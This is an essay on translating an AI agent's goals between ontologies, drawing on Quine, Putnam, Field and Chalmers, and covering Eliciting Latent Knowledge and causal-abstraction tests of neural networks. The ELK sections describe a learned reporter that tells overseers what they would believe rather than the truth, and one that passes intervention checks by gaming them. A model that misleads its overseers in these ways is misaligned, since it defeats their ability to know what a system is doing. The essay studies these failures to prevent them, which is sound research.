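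A designer who starts with a goal in one ontology still has to restate it as an experiment, and Kosoy leaves open how to do this. The corridor shows why this is not routine. One test for being in the second of four cells is to step right once and then left twice, and score 1 if the left end first appears on the last step. Another is to step right twice, and score 1 if the right end first appears on the second step. In the old corridor, both tests pick out only the second cell. In the new one, the first test scores the cells (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the second scores them (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A designer who believes in four cells has no reason to prefer one test to the other.

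## Why the evidence may not single out one translation

The sealed lamp in the previous section had two translations that fitted every observation equally well, and one of them reversed the agent's goal. Philosophers of language have argued about this problem since 1960, when W. V. Quine asked how far the evidence could settle what a foreign sentence means. A manual for translating one human language into another does much the same job as φ. Quine's claim goes further than the lamp example, because he thought that even a whole human language, with all its structure, would have more than one good translation.

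### The field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that no outsider has ever learned, without an interpreter or a related language to help. The linguist can observe only what strikes the speakers' senses and how they respond. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", or "Look, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether people agree. The linguist also has to guess which words mean yes and no. If people always answer "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can look for the one that means yes by repeating speakers' own remarks back to them and noting which answer they give.

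If the tests go perfectly, speakers agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". The two sentences then match, but the word "gavagai" might still apply to whole rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, to attached rabbit parts, to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist needs to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, which requires a translation of "the same". The same answers would show that gavagais are rabbits if a certain local phrase means "are the same", or that they are rabbit stages if it means "are stages of the same animal".

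A translation manual is a dictionary and a grammar that give an English sentence for every sentence of the other language. There are infinitely many sentences, so the linguist has to cut them into words and guess an equivalent for each word. According to Quine, the linguist can test only some of the resulting translations against the evidence, such as those of reports of what is in view, the words for "not", "and" and "or", and sentences that speakers accept or reject whatever happens. For the rest, the linguist can change one guess and adjust others to compensate. Two manuals could therefore fit everything that speakers say or would say, and still translate one sentence into two English sentences that cannot both be true. Quine based this argument on how few translations the evidence can test. He admitted that he had no worked example, since a second complete manual for a known language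 would take as much work as the first.

When translating a goal, it matters whether one uses the whole manual or only part of it. Suppose a speaker of this language asks a breeder for as many gavagais as possible. Ten rabbits that live for one year each are more rabbits than three that live for eight years each, but they contain fewer one-second rabbit stages, because they add up to 10 rabbit-years instead of 24. A breeder trying to maximize stages would therefore run the farm differently from one trying to maximize rabbits. The difference disappears if the breeder translates the whole request with one manual. A manual that translates "gavagai" as "rabbit stage" must also translate the local counting words in some roundabout way, such as "stages of this many different animals", or it would not fit what people say when they count rabbits. The translated request is then still for many rabbits.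 The breeder goes wrong only by taking "rabbit stage" from this manual and then counting in ordinary English. A designer could make the same mistake by locating one concept inside a learned model and writing the rest of the goal in her own terms.

### Permuting the objects

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, gave a more exact argument that does not rely on a foreign language. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that reference is indeterminate because any theory has unintended models, meaning interpretations that make all the theory's sentences true but attach the words to the wrong things.

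A small example shows how to construct one. A diamond, a lump of coal and a pebble, listed from lightest to heaviest, are on a table. A simple language names them A, B and C and has the predicates "shiny", "black" and "heavier than". Let π be the rearrangement that takes the diamond to the coal, the coal to the pebble and the pebble to the diamond. In the new interpretation, a name that referred to x refers to π(x), and a predicate that applied to x applies to π(x). Likewise, "heavier than" applies to the pair π(x), π(y) exactly when it used to apply to the pair x, y.

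| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | the diamond | the coal |
| B | the coal | the pebble |
| C | the pebble | the diamond |
| shiny | the diamond | the coal |
| black | the coal | the pebble |
| heavier than | coal over diamond, pebble over diamond, pebble over coal | pebble over coal, diamond over coal, diamond over pebble |

"A is shiny" was true because "A" named the diamond and "shiny" applied to the diamond. It is still true, because "A" now names the coal and "shiny" now applies to the coal. "B is heavier than C" was false and remains false. Longer sentences get their truth values from simple ones like these through words such as "not", "and" and "every". π neither adds nor removes objects, so "Exactly one thing is black" also stays true, and no sentence in the language changes its truth value.

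The rearrangements σ in the previous section had to be symmetries of the model, but π can be any permutation, because Putnam adjusts the predicates along with the names. Adding more structure to the theory therefore does not rule out the permuted interpretations.

The obvious reply is that "shiny" refers to whatever caused people to learn the word. Putnam answered that the permuted interpretation can adjust the word "causes" too. Critics, including the philosopher David Lewis, objected that causation itself, not anyone's theory of it, is supposed to fix what words refer to. The critics seem to be right about an agent that acts in the world. A robot's gripper closes on a particular object, and a customer who wanted the diamond will notice if the robot gives her coal.

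The permutation also leaves the agent's goal unchanged if it is applied consistently. Suppose the goal is to make the sentence "The customer holds A" true. If π is extended to cover the customer, "holds" is adjusted to match, and the same π is used in every possible state of the world, then the sentence is true in exactly the same states as before. A utility function that gives those states a value of 1 therefore has not changed. The agent fetches coal only if it combines the permuted "A" with the ordinary "holds", which is the same mistake the breeder made.

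### Rival theories and renamed ones

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked whether two scientific theories could predict all the same observations and still contradict each other. Trivial examples are easy to produce. If someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new edition contradicts the old one's claims about electrons but predicts the same readings on every instrument. Most people would say it is the same physics in an odd vocabulary. Quine therefore set aside rivals that are "reconcilable by reconstrual of predicates", meaning that one theory becomes equivalent to the other when suitable formulas replace its predicates. He said it was an open question whether our theory of the world must have rivals that cannot be reconciled in this way.

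Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proves that such a rival exists for every consistent theory that postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a computer program could list. The proof works for several definitions of when theories agree on the observations and when they count as the same theory. The thesis doesn't require the rival to be simple, so scientists may still have good reasons to prefer the theory they have.

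Even the trivial examples are risky for an agent with a goal. In one that Johannesson describes, a theory's author renames a theoretical term and adds that nothing falls under the old name. Physics with "electron*" in place of "electron", plus the sentence "There are no electrons", makes the same predictions as before. But an agent that wants electrons and looks up the old word will conclude that there are none. It would be in the same position as the agent that collected phlogiston, although only the vocabulary has changed. A φ that reconstrues the predicate, mapping "electron" to "electron*", would prevent this mistake.

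### Newton's mass

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that translation could fail even when the words stayed the same. He called two successive theories incommensurable if there is no common language into which both can be fully translated. He shared Quine's idea of a translation manual, but remarked that most or all of Quine's arguments could equally well support the opposite conclusion, that there may be no adequate manual where Quine saw many. Kuhn's best-known example was the word "mass". In Newton's physics mass is conserved, while in Einstein's it can turn into energy. At slow speeds, Einstein's theory yields equations that look like Newton's, but Kuhn denied that these are Newton's laws, because the words in them still have Einstein's meanings.

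Relativity has two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the value that someone travelling alongside it would measure. Its relativistic mass, m, grows with its speed v, where c is the speed of light:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²).

Hartry Field, in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), answered Kuhn by saying that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on how fast it moves. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.6²) = 1.25 kg, and its momentum, measured in kilograms times the speed of light, is 0.75. Relativistic mass fits Newton's first belief, since 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, but not his second, because it depends on speed. Rest mass fits only the second, since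 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Field concluded that no fact makes either quantity the one Newton meant. On his account, a sentence containing Newton's word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

A Newtonian might give an agent the rule "Keep the body's mass below 1.2 kg". The body at 0.6 of light speed obeys the rule if "mass" means rest mass and breaks it if "mass" means relativistic mass. In the notation of the earlier sections, there are two maps from the new states to the old, both single-valued functions. One copies the rest mass into the old model, and the other copies the relativistic mass. At 11 kilometres per second, about the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth, the two masses differ by less than one part in a billion, so nothing in the Newtonian's experience would have revealed that the rule had two readings. Carbon raised a different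 problem, because the old word covered two kinds of atom and the agent had to decide how to value each. Here a single body has two quantities, and the old word fits both.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, classifies incommensurability as a change of granularity, in which a model becomes more or less detailed while the environment stays the same. Mass fits this description because one quantity in the old model became two in the new one. But the extra detail does not settle what the agent should do. On Field's account, "The body's mass is below 1.2 kg" is neither true nor false. A historian of physics does not have to resolve this, but an agent steering the body must either slow it down or let it continue. Slowing to 0.55 of the speed of light would satisfy the rule on both readings, and a cautious agent might accept the delay. If the rule had instead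 said to keep the mass at exactly 1 kg, the agent could satisfy both readings only by stopping the body.

### What the critics can rule out

Many philosophers replied to Kuhn that meaning matters less than reference. Panu Raatikainen explains that, on their proposal, people can compare two theories as long as the words refer to the same things, even if the meanings have changed. He adds that some philosophers welcomed this, but numerous philosophers of science have been quite critical. The proposal suits a word like "gold", because people learned it from samples that are still around after the theory changes. It doesn't help with "mass", because, according to Field, Newton's word had no single referent to preserve.

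Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, argued in 1974 that the idea of a language wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. To count noises as statements, an interpreter has to think of them as true or false, and Davidson held that we have no grasp of what truth would be for sentences we could not translate at all. This argument addresses only total failure of translation. A modern physicist can translate nearly everything Newton wrote, but the trouble with "mass" remains. The argument is also about what can count as a language, whereas an artificial agent's internal states will steer its behaviour whether or not anyone can interpret them. An uninterpretable goal is therefore still a concern.

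Davidson's principle of charity is more useful. An interpreter can't work out what people mean without knowing what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to choose the interpretation that makes speakers mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. This rules out many perverse translation manuals, but it doesn't decide between the two readings of "mass". Both make a Newtonian's everyday beliefs true to within any error she could have measured, and each preserves one of her two principles. An interpretation that makes 999 of a speaker's 1,000 beliefs true would also satisfy charity, but the exception could be the belief her goal relies on. Davidson applied charity to desires as well, so interpreters assume that other people want roughly what they want themselves. When an artificial agent's goal is in doubt, interpreters can't assume this, because the agent's goal is what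 they are trying to find out.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia, he also denied that a theory of reference is needed or possible. The sentence about the customer fits this view, since it kept its truth value in every state while its parts changed their reference. The view is less useful to a designer who has to build a goal out of parts.

A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* discusses another idea that Quine considered and credited to Davidson. When two theories fit the same evidence but contradict each other, one can treat the words they disagree about as homonyms, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Both theories can then be true. Moore objects that a theory incompatible with the truth is still false as originally written. Treating the words as homonyms is an easy way to reconcile descriptions,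 but the rule about mass contains the word only once, so the agent must still determine which homonym the rule's author used.

Lewis thought that the world helps to fix what words mean. Some properties, such as electric charge, mark real similarities between things, while others group things almost arbitrarily. Lewis called properties of the first kind more natural, and held that a more natural property is more eligible to be what a word means. On this view, the best interpretation balances eligibility against fit with what people say. This rules out the permuted "shiny", which applies to the coal only because of an arbitrary π, and it favours whole rabbits over the scattered mass of all rabbits. It arguably favours rest mass too, since all observers agree on a body's rest mass but not on its relativistic mass.

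That may still be the wrong answer for the goal. If the author of the rule wanted to limit how much material the body contained, rest mass is the better reading. If she wanted to limit the damage it would do in a collision, relativistic mass is better, because damage depends on energy and momentum. Naturalness can't decide between these purposes. Many goals also concern things that are not natural in Lewis's sense, such as a fair trial or a grandmother's ring. And because Lewis measured naturalness by how briefly one can define a property in terms of the most basic ones, an agent needs to know the basic properties before it can apply the test. An agent that has just replaced its physics has also replaced its list of them. (Natural latents, which a later section explains, offer a formal answer to Quine.)

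### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Moore distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy by considering two contradictory accounts of some matter, one of them true, that are both compatible with all possible evidence. If some fact determines which account is true, the evidence merely underdetermines the choice, but if no fact does, the choice is indeterminate. Quine considered the choice between rival theories in the natural sciences underdetermined, and the choice between rival accounts of what words denote indeterminate. In his view, the physical facts settle which scientific theory is right, even if nobody can discover them all, but they don't settle which of two rival translation manuals is right.

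Quine argued that even someone who grew up speaking both languages may not be able to tell us which translation is right. She may have a definite way of matching sentences, recorded somewhere in her nerves, but another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language exactly as she does. The two would differ only when someone asked them to translate.

Moore's definition has the strange consequence that, in an indeterminate case, an account can agree with every fact and still be false. He acknowledges that many readers will find this absurd. It is less puzzling to say that no fact makes one of the fitting translations the correct one. The facts would still limit what a speaker's words can mean. They rule out translating "gavagai" as "kangaroo", and leave open only the choice between "rabbit" and the rivals that fit equally well. Similarly, a 2 kg body at rest breaks the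 rule about mass on either reading.

Philosophers disagree about when facts settle a choice that the evidence leaves open. Moore considers the possibility that facts about the brain, or about what causes people to use a word, would settle what the word denotes. He also considers the opposite view, that no fact settles anything beyond the evidence, which would make parts of physics indeterminate too. He asks how anyone could know that a fact settles the choice between biological theories but not the choice between translation manuals. An agent with several candidates for φ may not know whether any fact makes one of them correct.

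This matters once the agent assigns probabilities to translations. In the lamp example, the lamp really is either lit or dark. If the agent is 90% sure which of its new states is the lit one, it can give the corresponding translation a probability of 0.9, in the same sense that a weather forecast gives a probability of rain. Opening the box would show whether the translation was right, and it would still be right or wrong even if nobody could ever open the box.

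Suppose the agent gains 10 points by travelling at 0.6 of light speed and loses 100 by breaking the rule about mass. If p is the probability that "mass" means relativistic mass, the expected value of travelling at that speed is 10 − 100p, so the agent should do it only if p is below 0.1. If the rule's author had a definite purpose and wrote it in a notebook, finding the notebook would move p towards 0 or 1. But she may never have had a thought or a purpose that distinguished the two quantities. In that case, no discovery about her would favour p = 0.05 over p = 0.2, and no bet on the right reading could be settled. p is then the weight the agent gives the relativistic reading, and choosing it amounts to deciding how to treat the rule.

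The 0.503 in the corridor example is a number of this kind. An agent might have good reasons to choose some weights over others, and a later section covers the decision rules people have proposed for such cases.

### The same questions about AI systems

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this tradition to neural networks. In 1974 Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson had allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter has to work out a system's beliefs and goals from its network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. He defines beliefs and goals loosely enough to include a thermostat's goal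 of keeping a room at 70 degrees, so the project can proceed without settling whether machines have minds. Ideally it would produce a "thought log", which might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and gives a certain move an 80% chance of achieving it.

Nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers can record nearly all the computational facts about a network. These records remove the uncertainty that comes from being unable to look inside, but if Quine was right about the bilingual's nerves, translation would still be indeterminate. The next section describes a theorem on mapping networks to algorithms that raises a similar worry.

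Some comparisons between neural networks and Quine's linguist involve ambiguities that further tests could resolve. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, discusses an image classifier that had seen wolves only in snowy photographs and came to associate the label "wolf" with snow. He takes this to be an example of the inscrutability of reference, Quine's problem with "gavagai". But a photograph of a wolf on grass, or of snow with no wolf, would show what the classifier is responding to, whereas no photograph could distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages.

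According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on information, use or both. A state carries information about the things it correlates with, and its use is what it leads the system to do. Researchers check both when they look for inputs that activate part of a network and then change the activity to see how the output changes. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Amplifying it makes the model talk obsessively about the bridge, though pictures of other bridges can activate it too. He thinks theories based on information work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that theories based on use often leave much about what a state represents undetermined. In a network trained only on slow objects, neither information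 nor use would settle whether a unit that tracked mass represented rest mass or relativistic mass. The unit would correlate almost perfectly with both, and the network would use it in the same way whichever one it stood for.

Goals are harder to identify than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a proposition off a network's activity, if they have examples where they know whether the proposition is true. Chalmers notes that this works for states resembling beliefs but does not obviously extend to goals. One difficulty is that the state of the world does not show whether a system wants something. Behaviour gives some evidence, since on Chalmers's view part of having beliefs and desires is acting in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. But this constrains beliefs and desires only in combination. If an agent flips the lamp's switch once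 and then leaves it alone, it may want the lamp lit and have believed it was dark, or want it dark and have believed it was lit.

What a system's goals refer to may also depend on its environment. In 1975 Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes exactly like water but is not H₂O. He argued that the word "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets, even when the speakers are the same on the inside. Two networks with identical weights might then have different goals because of where they learned them. Chalmers suggests, as one solution, replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks usually loses little explanatory power. That seems right for explaining what a system does where it was trained. But if the system is sent to Twin Earth to fetch water, the choice of description matters, because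 an agent whose goal is the clear liquid around here will collect XYZ, while one whose goal is H₂O will find none.

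## Learned translators from a network's states to human concepts

De Blanc's search for φ starts from two models whose states are already listed, but a trained neural network comes with no such list. Its internal state is a long string of numbers, called activations, and nobody has written down which patterns in them stand for a diamond. Researchers therefore usually learn φ from examples, by training a probe on inputs they can describe themselves. They then count how often the probe gets the description right on examples they held back from training.

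A probe with a high score fits the cases the researchers could describe. It may be detecting the network's own concept of a diamond. But a flexible enough probe can also score well without using the network's concepts, by computing the answer from whatever information about the input the activations contain.

### The vault and its reporter

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the problem through an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera, other sensors and many moving parts, which in the right combination can defeat very sophisticated burglars. Its owner can watch the camera but can't work out how to operate all the parts. The system that operates them uses a learned program, the predictor, which takes the recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would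 follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate highly.

A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or puts a picture of the room in front of the lens, leads to footage that people like even if the diamond isn't safe. But the predictor could hardly have predicted this footage correctly without taking the fake or the picture into account somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out of the predictor.

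Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in English, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter is a learned φ from the predictor's internal states (O₁) to the owner's ordinary way of describing a room (O₀).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to questions with a clear right answer. If a burglar has carried off the diamond, it is not in the room under any interpretation, so the owner doesn't have to choose between meanings, as one does with rest mass and relativistic mass. In the terms of the previous section, the owner faces underdetermination without indeterminacy.

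### Two reporters with the same answers

To train the reporter, people label cases they fully understand. For example, they might let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows showing which depend directly on which. Given the first part of the footage and the actions, the predictor works out probabilities for the other variables, including the rest of the footage. They also model the owner's thinking as a Bayes net, but with different variables.

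One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the owner's variables from the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the owner has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the points where there is diamond and checks which of the owner's values they fall under. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

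Both could answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A burglar takes it behind a fake picture | A diamond | None | No | Yes |

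People label only the cases they can judge correctly from the footage and the actions. In those cases, what a person would believe is true, so both reporters make no errors in training. Held-out examples don't distinguish them either if people choose and label those in the same way. If a person does make a mistake, the human simulator copies it, while training penalizes the direct translator for giving the true answer.

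No observation could distinguish the sealed lamp's two translations. The vault is less hopeless because someone could walk in and look, but the owner lacks labels for the cases where the footage would mislead her.

She could try to get some by having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. The operator knows what he did, so his labels would expose a reporter that copies the observers, but not one that checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter still uses only human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors that no human knows about. AI assistants could expose more tricks by teaching people more physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might cost far more than training the predictor did.

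At the extreme, people could adopt whatever model predicts the footage best. That model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so they could predict the footage very well without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe. This is the same ontology identification problem that the builders of the diamond maximiser face, and Christiano and colleagues treat it as a central part of ELK.

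### Penalties on the wrong reporter

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, a designer can still prefer one for its other properties. Training would then minimise

L(φ) + λR(φ),

where L measures errors on the labelled cases, R is a penalty on some property of the reporter, such as its length, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since L is the same for both reporters, R decides between them.

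A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor's ontology is close to the human one, but it can favor the simulator when the predictor is very large. The simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons about the world, and its length doesn't depend on the predictor's size. The translator needs only something like a dictionary, but that dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies diverge. If the predictor describes the vault in terms of quantum fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to solid objects before it can answer questions about a burglar. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits to write down, and the translator takes 300,000 bits for each such step. The translator is then shorter than the simulator if it needs three steps, but longer if it needs four.

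Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal workings don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept. In their method, one side proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other describes a predictor on which it would fail. This predictor only has to be possible, not likely, because they want a way of training the reporter that works however the predictor reasons. Their counterexamples therefore leave open whether a complexity penalty would pick the right reporter for a network that somebody actually builds.

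They are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to work through the human's inferences from the beginning. The penalty helps only if the training cases include problems on which reasoning like a human takes a lot of computation. They leave open how to design such a dataset.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for further ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes to those that survived all the counterexamples it had already listed. It then described a new counterexample for each main family of winners.

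One winning proposal was to require the reporter to be continuous. For example, a burglar might hide a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in place. Over a series of attempts he raises the screen twice as fast each time, and on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the footage. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator reports that it is gone in the first nine but safe in the tenth, because a human watching the footage would no longer see the screen go up. A designer could therefore penalise any reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed.

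However, a small change in the predictor's state can stand for a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its conclusions as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" hardly alters the state but reverses the meaning. A correct translator's answers must change abruptly at that point, while a human simulator's may well change more smoothly. The designer could train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but the center doubts that one always exists. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later.

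In another winning idea, the designer trains a series of predictors, each a little better than the last, and adjusts the reporter a little each time. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions. After that, each small revision of the translator might be easier than replacing it with a simulator. This resembles the suggestion, in the section on de Blanc, that an agent could record how it built its new ontology out of the old.

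This fails if the predictor develops a second, unrelated way of making predictions. The new method might contribute 1% of the output at first, then 2%, and so on until it has taken over, so the predictor changes smoothly. But the translator needs an entirely new set of translations as soon as the new method appears, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's states and guess what people would believe about the rest. An ontology shift can therefore be abrupt even when everything an observer could measure from outside changes gradually.

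### What a guaranteed translator would imply

These counterexamples are aimed at particular methods. A more general argument is meant to show that no automatic method can be guaranteed to work if it learns the translation from a narrow set of examples.

Suppose such a method exists. It takes a set of easy cases with correct labels and a predictor whose calculations contain enough information to label cases beyond that set. It returns a reporter that never answers yes when the right answer is no, and that answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. That answer must be correct, so the designer can add the case to the set, train another predictor, and run the method again. As long as the designer keeps finding suitable predictors, the process can stop only when the set covers every case. A few labels about ordinary vaults would then lead to correct answers about situations so strange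 that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.

How people revise a concept depends on what they want it for. A surgical robot might propose to rebuild a dog as its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth, so it should not count as healthy. Making a mirror image of the diamond, however, takes away nothing that its owner cares about. A method that extended both concepts correctly would have to treat the same geometrical operation differently in the two cases, without having been told anything about what people value. It could not avoid the problem by refusing to answer when a case became too strange, because it would need to know what people value to recognise which cases were too strange. On this argument, the guarantee is probably impossible, because the method would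 have no source of information about values.

This argument is not a proof. One gap is that the reporter can improve at every round without ever covering all cases. Suppose the easy cases are recordings of up to an hour, and each round only teaches the reporter to ignore one more blank second at the end. Even after infinitely many rounds, it would have learned nothing about an unfamiliar kind of burglary. To rule this out, we would need a guarantee that each round covers a certain share of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger requirement.

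A more damaging objection is that the argument starts with questions that have an objective answer in every case under consideration, but gets its surprising conclusion from cases in which the concept itself is in doubt. Without the doubtful cases, the process could reach every remaining case without settling any question about values. That may be all the owner of the vault needs. If a burglar grinds the diamond to powder and leaves the powder on the pedestal, the reporter can answer "unclear", and the system can look for a plan that leaves the diamond plainly intact. The mirror-image dog still shows that someone has to decide which cases count as doubtful. But a cautious reporter can answer "unclear" too often without doing much harm, so it needs only a rough idea of where the doubtful cases begin.

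The remaining dispute is about how much the first labels imply. Repeating the method can't add information, so whatever the tenth round certifies must already follow from those labels and the method's own assumptions. A defender of the argument can accept this and treat the rounds as steps in one long inference. Two possible worlds can match on every easy case and differ on a hard one, and a method that must never certify a case wrongly could not certify the hard case in either world.

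That reasoning doesn't rule out learning to tell cats from dogs from photographs, because such a classifier only has to be right most of the time on photographs like the ones it learned from. The guarantee for the vault has to cover every case, including those an intelligent system has searched out because they look good on camera. Weakening the guarantee helps less than one might expect. If each round were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the chance that a hundred rounds were all sound would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

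So a method can extend a concept beyond its examples, but only by relying on assumptions that the examples don't supply.

### Testing a translation by intervening

So far, the reporter has only read the predictor's state. A stricter test would be to change the state and see whether the effects make sense, as one of the prize-winning proposals did. The designer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to say, for example, that the diamond is gone. The predictor then recalculates everything that depends on the change, and people check whether the reporter's other answers fit.

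The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass this test without translating anything. It monitors one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If that part has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a code for the change the designer wanted, then simulates a human who has been asked to suppose that the change took place. Writing the code takes only a small alteration, so the search for the smallest alteration will find it.

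Researchers who study real networks use a more exact test of the same kind, which checks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test has a similar weakness. In one of its examples, the input is a row of four objects, and the network has to say whether the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. One algorithm computes whether the first two are equal (L) and whether the last two are equal (R), then checks whether L and R agree. Another computes only L separately and does the rest in a single step.

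An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network.

The variables are rarely stored in single neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns the activations of a layer into an equal number of new coordinates. They assign some of the coordinates to L, some to R, and leave the rest unassigned. (Sutter and colleagues also call this map φ. Strictly, it is the first half of a translation in the sense used so far, and the second half reads the value of L from L's coordinates.)

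To perform an interchange intervention on L, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source. She applies φ to both sets of activations, replaces the base's L coordinates with the source's, converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹, and lets the network finish its calculation. She also runs the algorithm on the base with the source's value of L. For example, if L is true and R is false in the base, the algorithm ordinarily answers no. If L is false in the source, the replacement makes L and R agree, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. The network passes if its answer also changes to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes on examples not used to fit φ.

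### Why a perfect map exists

The theorem concerns alignment maps with no restriction on their complexity. It says that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for pieces of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some set of activations from which the rest of the network gives that answer.
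- The network is large enough to match each variable in the algorithm to a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The result covers interventions that use only values some input could produce, which is also how researchers run the test in practice.

A small version of the task shows how the proof works. Suppose that there are only four inputs:

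| Input | L | R | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Let φ map the activations for each input to two coordinates that both contain the input's number, so that input 1 becomes (1, 1) and input 2 becomes (2, 2). The first coordinate represents L and the second represents R, since the input's number determines both. An intervention that puts the L of input 2 into input 1 gives (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so the designer of φ can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The L of input 2 and the R of input 1 are both yes, so the algorithm answers yes. The designer therefore chooses unused activations from which the rest of the network also answers yes. If she matches the algorithm's answer in the same way for the other eleven mixed pairs, the network passes every test.

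The designer could just as easily have assigned the first coordinate to R. The pair (2, 1) would then stand for the L of input 1 and the R of input 2. Those values disagree, so she would choose activations that lead the network to output "no". That map also gets a perfect score. The network is the same in both cases, and it may not compute L or R separately anywhere.

A countably infinite set of inputs makes little difference, because there are more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate can still hold a code that identifies the input. When an intervention overwrites the other neurons, the spare neuron keeps the base input's code, and there are always enough unused activations for each answer.

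The first map makes the statement "this network computes L" true, but another map would make a rival statement true. Putnam's permuted interpretation similarly kept every sentence true by changing what all the words referred to. If an interpreter can choose any interpretation after seeing the facts, we learn very little about the network from finding that some interpretation fits.

### What the fitted maps found

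The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, and its proof constructs one using full knowledge of the network and every input. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Ordinary training might not find such a map from a limited number of examples, so they tested whether it would, using three kinds of alignment map. The simplest left the activations unchanged and assigned individual neurons to variables. The second was linear, which here means that it could rotate or reflect the activation space but not bend it. The third was a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

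On the task with four objects, a small three-layer network learned to answer almost perfectly. With linear maps, accuracy for both algorithms dropped sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that L and R had become hard to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most powerful maps still reached more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

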